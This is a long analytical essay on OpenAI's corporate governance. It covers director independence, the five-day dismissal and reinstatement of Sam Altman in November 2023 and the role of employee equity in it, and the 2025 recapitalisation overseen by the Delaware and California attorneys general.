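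But a duty to the mission would not have settled how the directors should vote. A director could honestly believe that an early launch would pay for safety research or keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful competitor. Both sides could have quoted the line in OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) suggested that such statements may have made it harder for the directors to determine to whom they owed loyalty when they dismissed Altman.

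### What investors and employees had agreed to

In 2019 OpenAI placed a warning in a large purple box at the start of the agreements in which investors and employees accepted that the mission came first. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed interests held by employees, opens with a similar notice warning that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash flow on research. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz report that, in the agreement for the company in which Microsoft invested, OpenAI advised treating an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

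An employee who objected to the delay could do little about it under the Aestas agreement. Holders needed the company's consent to sell their interests or withdraw. If they left their jobs, the company could require them to withdraw, and they then lost any interests they had not yet earned through length of service. They also lost the rest unless they signed a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days.

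Outside investors had little formal power either. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without receiving a board seat, according to Fortune (2023), and no investor could vote out the nonprofit's directors. But OpenAI needed billions more, and investors could refuse to provide it. The directors could not run the company for long without investors' support, even though they could lawfully ignore investors' wishes on any one product.

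### What counted as independent

OpenAI also promised that most of its directors would be independent. ProMarket points out that OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as having no equity in the for-profit company. American stock exchanges use a broader definition that excludes a company's own executives. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, but he could count as independent under OpenAI's definition because he held no shares directly.

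In November 2023, OpenAI had to count Altman to keep its promise that most directors would hold no financial stake. Fan and Nguyen count only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent, which is half the board. In 2019, five of the eight directors did not work for OpenAI, so most of the board could have met this stricter test. OpenAI now lists Altman separately from its independent directors.

A ban on shares does not cover everything that might sway a director. A chief executive's salary, status and career depend on the company's success whether or not he owns part of it. The rule also did not bar directors from holding outside investments like Altman's.

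Some of the outside directors had other business interests too. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was investing in OpenAI. He left in March 2023 because his other investments, which the rule on OpenAI stakes did not cover, might create conflicts. D'Angelo stayed while his company developed Poe, which gives users access to AI chatbots. Fan and Nguyen call Poe a competitor of OpenAI, but D'Angelo has described the two as closer to collaborators.

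Fan and Nguyen also question the independence of McCauley and Toner because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to risks from AI. This objection is weaker because OpenAI wanted directors who would put its mission ahead of profit, and people who worry about AI risk are natural candidates. They have a better point about McCauley's links to Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to Anthropic, because a director could favour a competitor without owning shares in OpenAI.

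The rule did not cover personal loyalty either. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had founded OpenAI together, and under the 2016 bylaws the existing directors elected new ones. A new director could therefore owe the seat partly to the chief executive the board was supposed to oversee.

The outside directors also relied on people who did own shares. Because the directors had other jobs, they would have learned about a risky product largely from OpenAI's executives and researchers, many of whom stood to gain from its launch. Those people could not vote, but they could still decide what to tell the board, and they could threaten to leave, as they did after Altman's dismissal.

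Fried and Reiter argue that directors without stakes have no financial reason to serve the mission well, just as they have none to put profit first. A company cannot easily tie directors' pay to how much they have benefited humanity, because nobody can measure that, and investors cannot replace directors who do badly.

The two scholars see a warning in the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever then gave the distributor what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had started an expensive dispute for Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

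Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did something similar when they dismissed Altman. Their argument rests on only two companies, and they acknowledge that Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever had settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. Still, both cases suggest that directors with no financial stake can defy investors without advancing the mission.

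### What the rule cost the founders

The rule only slightly limited whom the founders could put on the board. If two directors held shares, at least three others had to hold none. Brockman and Sutskever held shares and Altman did not, so adding two outsiders without shares would have satisfied the rule. The founders would then have held three of five seats, enough to decide every ordinary question, including who should be chief executive. On a conflict vote, the two outsiders could have outvoted Altman.

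The founders gave up more than the rule required. In 2019 they held three of eight board seats, so the other five directors could have outvoted them on anything. This is better evidence than the rule that they were willing to be overruled. But they also had a say in who the other directors were. These included Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, who had carried messages between the founders and Musk in 2017.

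The directors also had a lot of power over their own rules. Under the 2016 bylaws they were the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. If OpenAI put the limits on stakes in those bylaws, a majority of the directors could have repealed the limits without asking anyone else. If it put them in its agreements with investors and employees, the other parties might have profited from looser limits. Judged by who could reverse them, the limits were a weak commitment.

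Outsiders had little chance of enforcing the rules. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and ordinary members of the public could not sue it for neglecting its mission. That left the attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. The campaign group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general that the office can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes or is persistently mismanaged. Musk's lawsuit raised the possibility that a large donor could also enforce the mission, but he sued too late.

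Dissolving OpenAI would have been an extreme response to one director's shareholding, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that regulators with depleted budgets struggle to act. Attorneys general have more influence when a company needs their cooperation. In October 2025, for instance, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments on safety oversight.

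### The power to dismiss the chief executive

Despite these gaps, OpenAI's directors had a power that few technology founders give to outsiders. Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could dismiss any officer with or without cause, subject to any employment contract. Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business, told Fortune that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", without consulting investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, and Microsoft learned of it about a minute before the public. Fan and Nguyen report that the law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for a new board, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

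The limits on directors' stakes were not enough on their own to make Altman's dismissal possible. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were only half the board, so in an ordinary vote they needed a founder's support, which Sutskever, who held shares, gave them. Five outside directors on the 2019 board could have dismissed Altman without any founder's support, but OpenAI had let that outside majority lapse while still following its own rule.

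Altman was much less secure than a founder whose shares carry extra votes, who can replace directors before they can fire him. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had offered to make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would work with them, and by 2023 Altman was in roughly that position. Even a large shareholding would not have protected him, because OpenAI's shareholders could not vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

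## How employees' shares helped reverse Altman's dismissal

Altman's dismissal lasted from Friday 17 November 2023 until the following Tuesday night. It is the only time OpenAI's directors have openly used their power against its chief executive, and so the only full test of a board on which most members could hold no financial stake. The directors acted lawfully, but Altman returned after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Those employees held claims on OpenAI's profits worth about $25 billion, and investors were about to buy some of those claims at three times that spring's price.

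### The five days

Ilya Sutskever cast the deciding vote. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He evidently did not expect the earlier board, with its larger majority of outside directors, to vote against Altman.

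Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them.

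Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to court records examined by GeekWire. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

On Thursday evening the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they dismissed Altman and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, though early reports said one minute. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. The head of research and several colleagues then resigned too. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology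 officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would also resign.

Investors could not vote the directors out, so they looked for other ways to pressure them. Fortune (2023) reported that some considered suing. Microsoft's lawyers spent Saturday setting up a subsidiary that could employ anyone who left OpenAI, and by evening had the papers ready to file on Monday.

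The directors were also looking for a way to resolve the crisis. Sutskever testified that they held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, Toner was the most supportive, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might have blocked a merger anyway, since a 2019 OpenAI memo lists mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval.

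On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

In the staff letter, which appeared on Monday, employees told the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, or they might follow him to Microsoft. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that more than 700 of the 770 employees signed. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Murati and Sutskever both signed, and that Sutskever said publicly he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

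Altman spent Tuesday negotiating his return and asking Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon, though he later testified that the board could have ignored him, as GeekWire reported. Microsoft also proposed 13 or 14 candidates. None got a seat at first, according to The American Bazaar.

That night OpenAI announced a board of three. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers were new. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

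### What the staff stood to lose

In 2023, OpenAI's employees held profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. These units entitled them to part of the company's future profits, and investors priced them much like shares. When Altman lost his job, a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was close to completing a tender offer for some of these units that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. HRKatha notes that this was about three times the valuation in an April funding round, which is often reported as $29 billion, though accounts vary slightly.

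The buyers had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive kept working on it but assumed he would come back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price.

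An employee might have held units worth $2 million at the tender price. According to Best of AI, a typical grant at the time was that size, and employees earned it over four years.

| Outcome | OpenAI's valuation | Value of the units |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the tender goes ahead | $86 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI survives, but at the earlier price | $29 billion | $0.67 million |
| The staff leave and OpenAI collapses | Close to zero | Perhaps nothing |

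The middle figure is $2 million × 29/86. If the employee thought the two bad outcomes equally likely without Altman, the units would have an expected value of about $0.34 million, so Altman's return would be worth about $1.66 million to the employee. That is five and a half years' pay at a base salary of $300,000, a common starting figure at OpenAI. Some people had far more at stake. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis, put key employees' units at $10 million or more and assumed that the employees had already lost the money.

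The best estimate of the total comes from Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer. According to Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, Lightcap told Altman and Nadella during the crisis that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. Lightcap was probably using the tender price, at which $29 billion is about a third of the company. Siegler instead compares the figure with OpenAI's earlier valuation of $29 billion, which would mean the staff owned the whole company, even though Microsoft and other investors also had large claims.

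The Information reported that the buyers planned to take up to $1 billion of stock in the tender, and possibly more. That is about 4% of $25 billion, so most of the staff's wealth would have stayed in OpenAI even if the sale had closed before the dismissal.

### Why a lawful dismissal was not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the next chief executive would need employees to run the company. If 700 people had left, OpenAI would have kept its software and trained models but would have had about 70 people to operate and improve them.

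OpenAI would also have struggled to raise money. Investors who were considering a lawsuit were unlikely to put in more, and Siegler points out that much of Microsoft's $13 billion consisted of computing credits and future commitments. OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's machines. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own researchers. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, the company would have had good reason to redirect that capacity to them, as far as its contracts allowed. Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

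Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). "Complete control" overstates Microsoft's legal position, but the company did have most of what OpenAI needed to operate.

OpenAI's rule on directors' stakes did not address employees' financial interests, and it hardly could have, because the company used equity to recruit them. Employees therefore had a great deal to lose if OpenAI's value collapsed, while the board had little. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent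 with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think these were among them.

Toner's reply makes sense for a director whose duty is to humanity, and a board without shares is supposed to be free to think that way. But an employee with $2 million in units would have heard it as a threat.

Microsoft's offer then weakened the case for letting OpenAI fail. If the staff could continue the same work at Microsoft, OpenAI's collapse would not stop or slow that work for long, but would move it to a company with no nonprofit board above it. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She added that it made the employees' threat to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

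Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported that Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman but acknowledged offering to spend up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft. Nadella said he had feared that the staff would go to competitors. His account is plausible, because Microsoft depended on OpenAI's technology and would have lost heavily if OpenAI's researchers had gone to Google. Whatever his motive, the offer would have pressured the directors.

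### Whether the tender offer caused the reversal

The tender could not have influenced the outside directors directly, because they had no units to sell. If it caused the reversal, it did so mainly by making employees more willing to sign the letter.

Some employees said money was the reason. One told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". These remarks come from a few anonymous people speaking to one publication, so they do not show how many of the 700 felt the same way.

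The order of events does not show whether employees acted out of loyalty or to protect the sale of their units. They were promising to resign within hours of the dismissal, before any newspaper had reported that the sale was in danger, which suggests loyalty. But anyone planning to sell units in the next few weeks would have realised at once that losing the chief executive might deter buyers.

Altman certainly had loyal supporters. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk to get Sam Altman* (Carter, 2023) reported that some signatories held work visas they could have lost by quitting. How much loyalty this proves depends on whether they expected to carry out the threat. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to" leave, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, and anyone who expected the board to give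 in, or Microsoft to arrange a new visa, was taking a much smaller risk.

Several of the best-known signatories had serious doubts about Altman. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, testified that she wanted him back because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and because the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sarkari Forms reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Campbell may well have had units too, but her reason concerned the mission and resembles Toner's explanation of the board's change of mind.

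Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though, by Lightcap's figures, his own vested units were worth about $4 billion, more than almost anyone else at OpenAI could have had at risk. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and Fortune (2026) reports his testimony that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction. His vote is good evidence that a large stake does not always decide what a person does. His signing of the letter is harder to interpret, because saving the company would also have saved his $4 billion.

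The directors made the staff's choice easier by explaining so little. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had produced no evidence for their allegations, as PYMNTS noted. The directors did have specific examples. Altman had told them that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Meanwhile, McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

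A fuller explanation might not have survived scrutiny. Sutskever admitted relying on Murati's account of several incidents without speaking to the other people involved, and said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, published in March 2024, also said the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said the directors had acted without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders. Zilis objected that the law firm had not told the public what really happened.

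Peer pressure probably added many names, so near-unanimity is weak evidence of a shared motive. Some employees felt pushed to sign, according to Wccftech, and as the list grew, anyone who hadn't signed risked looking disloyal to a chief executive who seemed likely to return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 employees would have signed whatever anyone else did, another 250 once the first group had signed, and the other 270 once they saw 500 names. All 770 would then sign, although only about a third would have done so without the others.

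Microsoft's promise to match pay came too late to explain most of the signatures, though it is often cited as another cause. More than 700 people had already signed when Scott made the promise publicly on Tuesday. But the letter mentioned an earlier assurance that Microsoft would have jobs for everyone, which probably did encourage people to sign.

If employees had been certain that Microsoft would match their pay, they would also have had less financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, because they could have taken the same money at Microsoft. But they had reason to doubt the promise, which was only verbal, and one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay for lost equity. Someone with $2 million in units who saw a 50% chance that Microsoft would match them in full, and otherwise pay nothing for them, would value the promise at $1 million. This person would still be $1 million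 better off if Altman returned and the tender went ahead. An uncertain offer like this can be good enough to make employees' threat to leave believable, even though they would prefer to stay.

Employees' equity was probably important to the reversal because it gave nearly all of them, including those with no particular attachment to Altman, a reason to want the crisis over quickly. The tender offer made that wealth feel real by giving it a recent price and a payment date within weeks, but it probably wasn't enough to cause the reversal by itself and may not have been necessary. Without the directors' silence and Microsoft's offer, the same employees would have had less reason to side with Altman and nowhere obvious to go together.

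### What would separate the causes

Records that could settle much of this probably exist. OpenAI knew how many units each employee held and who was eligible to sell, and the organisers of the letter may know when each person signed. If money was the main cause, employees with large holdings should have signed earlier and at a higher rate than recent recruits with few units, even among people who knew Altman equally well. If the tender mattered in its own right, employees who planned to sell should have signed sooner than those with similar holdings who planned to keep their units.

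If employees signed out of loyalty, those who had worked closely with Altman would have signed early, however many shares they owned. If they signed under peer pressure, signatures would have come in bursts, team by team, shortly after a manager signed. Because more than 90% of the staff signed, the timing would be far more informative than the final count. Private messages from Friday night would also help, because employees wrote them before there was a public list to join.

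Even good data of this kind would not fully separate financial motives from loyalty, because senior employees tended to have both more units and closer ties to Altman. The ideal comparison would be with a similar dismissal after the tender had closed. There was no such dismissal, but the planned sale was small relative to employees' holdings. If the directors had waited until January, current and former employees might have had $1 billion in cash between them, and the staff would still have held most of their $25 billion in OpenAI.

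The sale went ahead after Altman returned. OpenAI gave employees until 5 January 2024 to take part, and Gulf News reported that the deal closed at the original $86 billion valuation. Five days of near-collapse had not lowered the price, so employees who thought his return would protect their wealth were right.

### Whether the founders designed the board to fail

In practice the directors had much less control than OpenAI's legal documents gave them. They could not make Altman's dismissal last once the staff and the largest investor had agreed on an alternative.

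A suspicious reader might conclude that the founders had intended this. They decided who would be paid in equity, and Brockman had known since at least 2018 that OpenAI was losing recruits over pay. They could have foreseen that employees with billions of dollars in units would resist a board that put that money at risk. On this reading, the founders could safely promise to submit to disinterested directors because the staff would protect them.

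The events of November 2023 do not fit that theory well. Sutskever, a founder with a seat on the board, did not foresee the revolt even on the day he voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had to set up its subsidiary from scratch over a weekend, which suggests that nobody had planned a rescue. A simpler explanation for the equity is that technology start-ups commonly pay their staff this way because they cannot match the salaries at large companies, and OpenAI was competing with Google for the same researchers. The founders may have been careless about how this would affect the board's power, but that would not show that they planned it.

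Altman's behaviour that week is more direct evidence about Altman himself. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer pressed him at trial about his conditions for returning, which included the departure of the old board. Altman testified that he came back because he "cared about the mission and the people". He may have sincerely believed that the directors were wrecking the mission they were supposed to protect, and a founder who had wanted the board to constrain him could have believed that too. Even so, when the board used its most important power and dismissed him, he helped to reverse the dismissal.

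Altman returned without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation of his conduct under directors he did not fully control. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned him that his future would depend on Summers, whom Smith called "mercurial". Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it. The new directors had the same legal right as the old ones to dismiss him.

Removing Altman has probably become harder since his dismissal, because directors would now face a workforce about five times as large, which received roughly $6 billion of stock in 2025 alone.

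## How OpenAI's founding limits were rewritten

By October 2025, less than two years after Altman's return, OpenAI had replaced much of the legal structure under which its directors had dismissed him. The founders had written limits on profit and control into several documents. The directors could change some of these limits by themselves, but giving up the nonprofit's assets or its control of the business would attract the attention of state officials.

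### Who could amend the founding documents

The firmest promise is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015. It "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and barred private people from benefiting from its income or assets. If the nonprofit closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to a government. The directors could vote to amend the certificate, but they could not turn charitable property into private wealth by a vote alone, because attorneys general supervise such property.

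The directors rewrote the nonprofit's purpose. In 2015 its specific purpose was to provide funding for the research, development and distribution of AI technology. By April 2020 it was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to the amended certificate that Not For Private Gain (2025) cites. Because that goal is so distant, directors have more room to decide what serves it.

The bylaws were easier to change because the directors alone could amend them. On a board of six, four directors could hold a meeting, and three of those four could amend the bylaws.

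In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Keeping this promise could be extremely expensive. The Charter has no amendment procedure and gives nobody the power to enforce it, so OpenAI's leaders could withdraw the promise by publishing a new version.

The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm was a binding contract that put the mission ahead of profit. Delaware law lets the members of such a company choose how to amend their agreement, and the procedure OpenAI chose is not well documented. The nonprofit managed the company, so its directors almost certainly had to agree to any change. Investors would have wanted a say in changes that reduced their returns, but they had no reason to resist changes that increased them.

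### The profit cap

The cap on investors' profits was a limit of this last kind. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the remaining $2 billion. If the stake had earned only $200 million, the investor would have kept it all. The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

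OpenAI announced the cap in 2019, but the public learned from the press that the company had later loosened it. In November 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would have more than doubled after four years and reached about 620 times after ten. The investor in the example could then have kept the whole $3 billion, leaving nothing for the nonprofit.

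Of all the revisions, this one is probably the strongest evidence against the view that the limits were meant to be binding. Investors gained at the nonprofit's expense, and no regulator is known to have reviewed the change. OpenAI may have needed to offer better terms to raise money, and directors with stakes were supposed to sit out such votes. But even the directors without stakes had apparently agreed to give away part of what the founders had promised to humanity.

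### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a much larger change: turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder.

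Investors were pressing for a simpler structure. *The OpenAI governance transition* notes that SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on this change or a similar one. OpenAI's leaders therefore stood to lose a lot of money if they kept the old arrangement.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024 in response to news reports. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

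Some critics thought the price was too low. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit should receive a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. In October 2024, he put this premium at $30 billion or more (The Markup, 2025). By January 2025, press reports valued the nonprofit's entire proposed stake at about $30 billion. If Weissman was right, that stake would at most have covered the nonprofit's control, leaving nothing for its claim on future profits.

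Others thought the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and other critics signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued that ending the nonprofit's control would violate the directors' duty to its beneficiaries. The same month, in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to stop the restructuring and have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits.

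On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

Jennings's office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. She had an interest in taking credit, but her account fits the sequence of events. OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. A nonprofit that appoints every director protects a company's mission, and it also protects the managers from unwelcome buyers.

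The May announcement left two gaps. OpenAI said it would abolish the profit caps, so the nonprofit would lose its claim to all profits above them. Not For Private Gain also warned that the new company's directors would only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, not put it first.

### What the two states obtained

Both attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for commitments. The nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

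| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit's power** | Manages the business | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints every PBC director and can block unsafe releases |
| **Place of the mission** | Ahead of profit in all decisions | At best, balanced against profit | Ahead of profit on safety and security only |
| **Nonprofit's financial claim** | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the price rises enough |
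| **Control of AGI** | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |

The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees these matters and can halt a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. Some of these terms preserved powers the committee already had, but OpenAI now has to tell California before materially changing them.

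Lobbying is one activity where profit and the mission might conflict but the safety rule may not apply. If OpenAI could make more money by campaigning against a law that would benefit the public, its directors could weigh the profit against the public benefit.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also sets out who can change the new arrangement. The nonprofit holds a special class of OpenAI shares, Class N, that lets it appoint the PBC's directors. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or weaken the shares' rights. But the nonprofit's board may give up the shares.

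The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its own rights. This requirement does not let the state veto these steps, and three weeks is short compared with the year the first review took, but it would still give Bonta or his successor time to go to court. OpenAI must pay for any experts the office needs and cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. In Schelling's terms, a third party can now refuse to release OpenAI from the founders' promise, although that third party is an elected official with many other duties.

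The Charter remains the easiest document to change. The PBC promised to publish it and to use its principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this a key concession. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise to stop competing would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate, and OpenAI has not put it there. California's list of changes that require notice does not mention the Charter.

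The agreement also changed the test for whether a director is independent. OpenAI had treated directors as independent if they held no equity. Most of the PBC's directors must now be independent in a different sense: they cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. Altman can therefore no longer count as independent. But the PBC's board decides who qualifies, and the agreement does not expressly bar independent directors from owning shares. The new test is harder for outsiders to check than the old one, because it depends partly on the directors' opinion of one another.

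### Whether 26% was a fair exchange

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion when the deal closed. A tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

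On paper this made the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the largest charity in the United States. Whether the exchange was fair depends on what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion OpenAI paid out and everything after that, because the caps would have stopped everyone else from collecting more.

| Total paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's portion under the old terms | Nonprofit's portion with 26% |
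|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit up to a total of about $1.3 trillion, and the old ones are better beyond that. The exchange gave the nonprofit much more money if OpenAI becomes just a very large company, but the nonprofit gave up most of its claim if AGI produces more wealth than any company has ever earned, which is the outcome the founders designed the cap for. Raising the caps had already reduced that claim, because OpenAI would have had to earn more before the nonprofit came out ahead.

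A warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, makes up for some of this loss. It pays off if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get. It also has not disclosed the final terms of the caps, so outsiders cannot replace the invented $1 trillion with a real figure. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. California accepted that the terms were fair or reasonable, relying on information OpenAI supplied.

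The warrant also rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth, as Not For Private Gain observed, but the nonprofit's safety committee may have to slow the company down. A nonprofit with $14 million and a distant claim on enormous profits had less to lose from delaying a product than one with $167 billion in shares.

### The two boards in 2026

The Foundation and the PBC have mostly the same directors. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". It also means the directors who are supposed to supervise the PBC for the public's benefit are mostly supervising themselves. To address this, California required them to take annual training on their separate duties to each board.

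Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. An obvious counterexample is that the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, although he returned after only five days.

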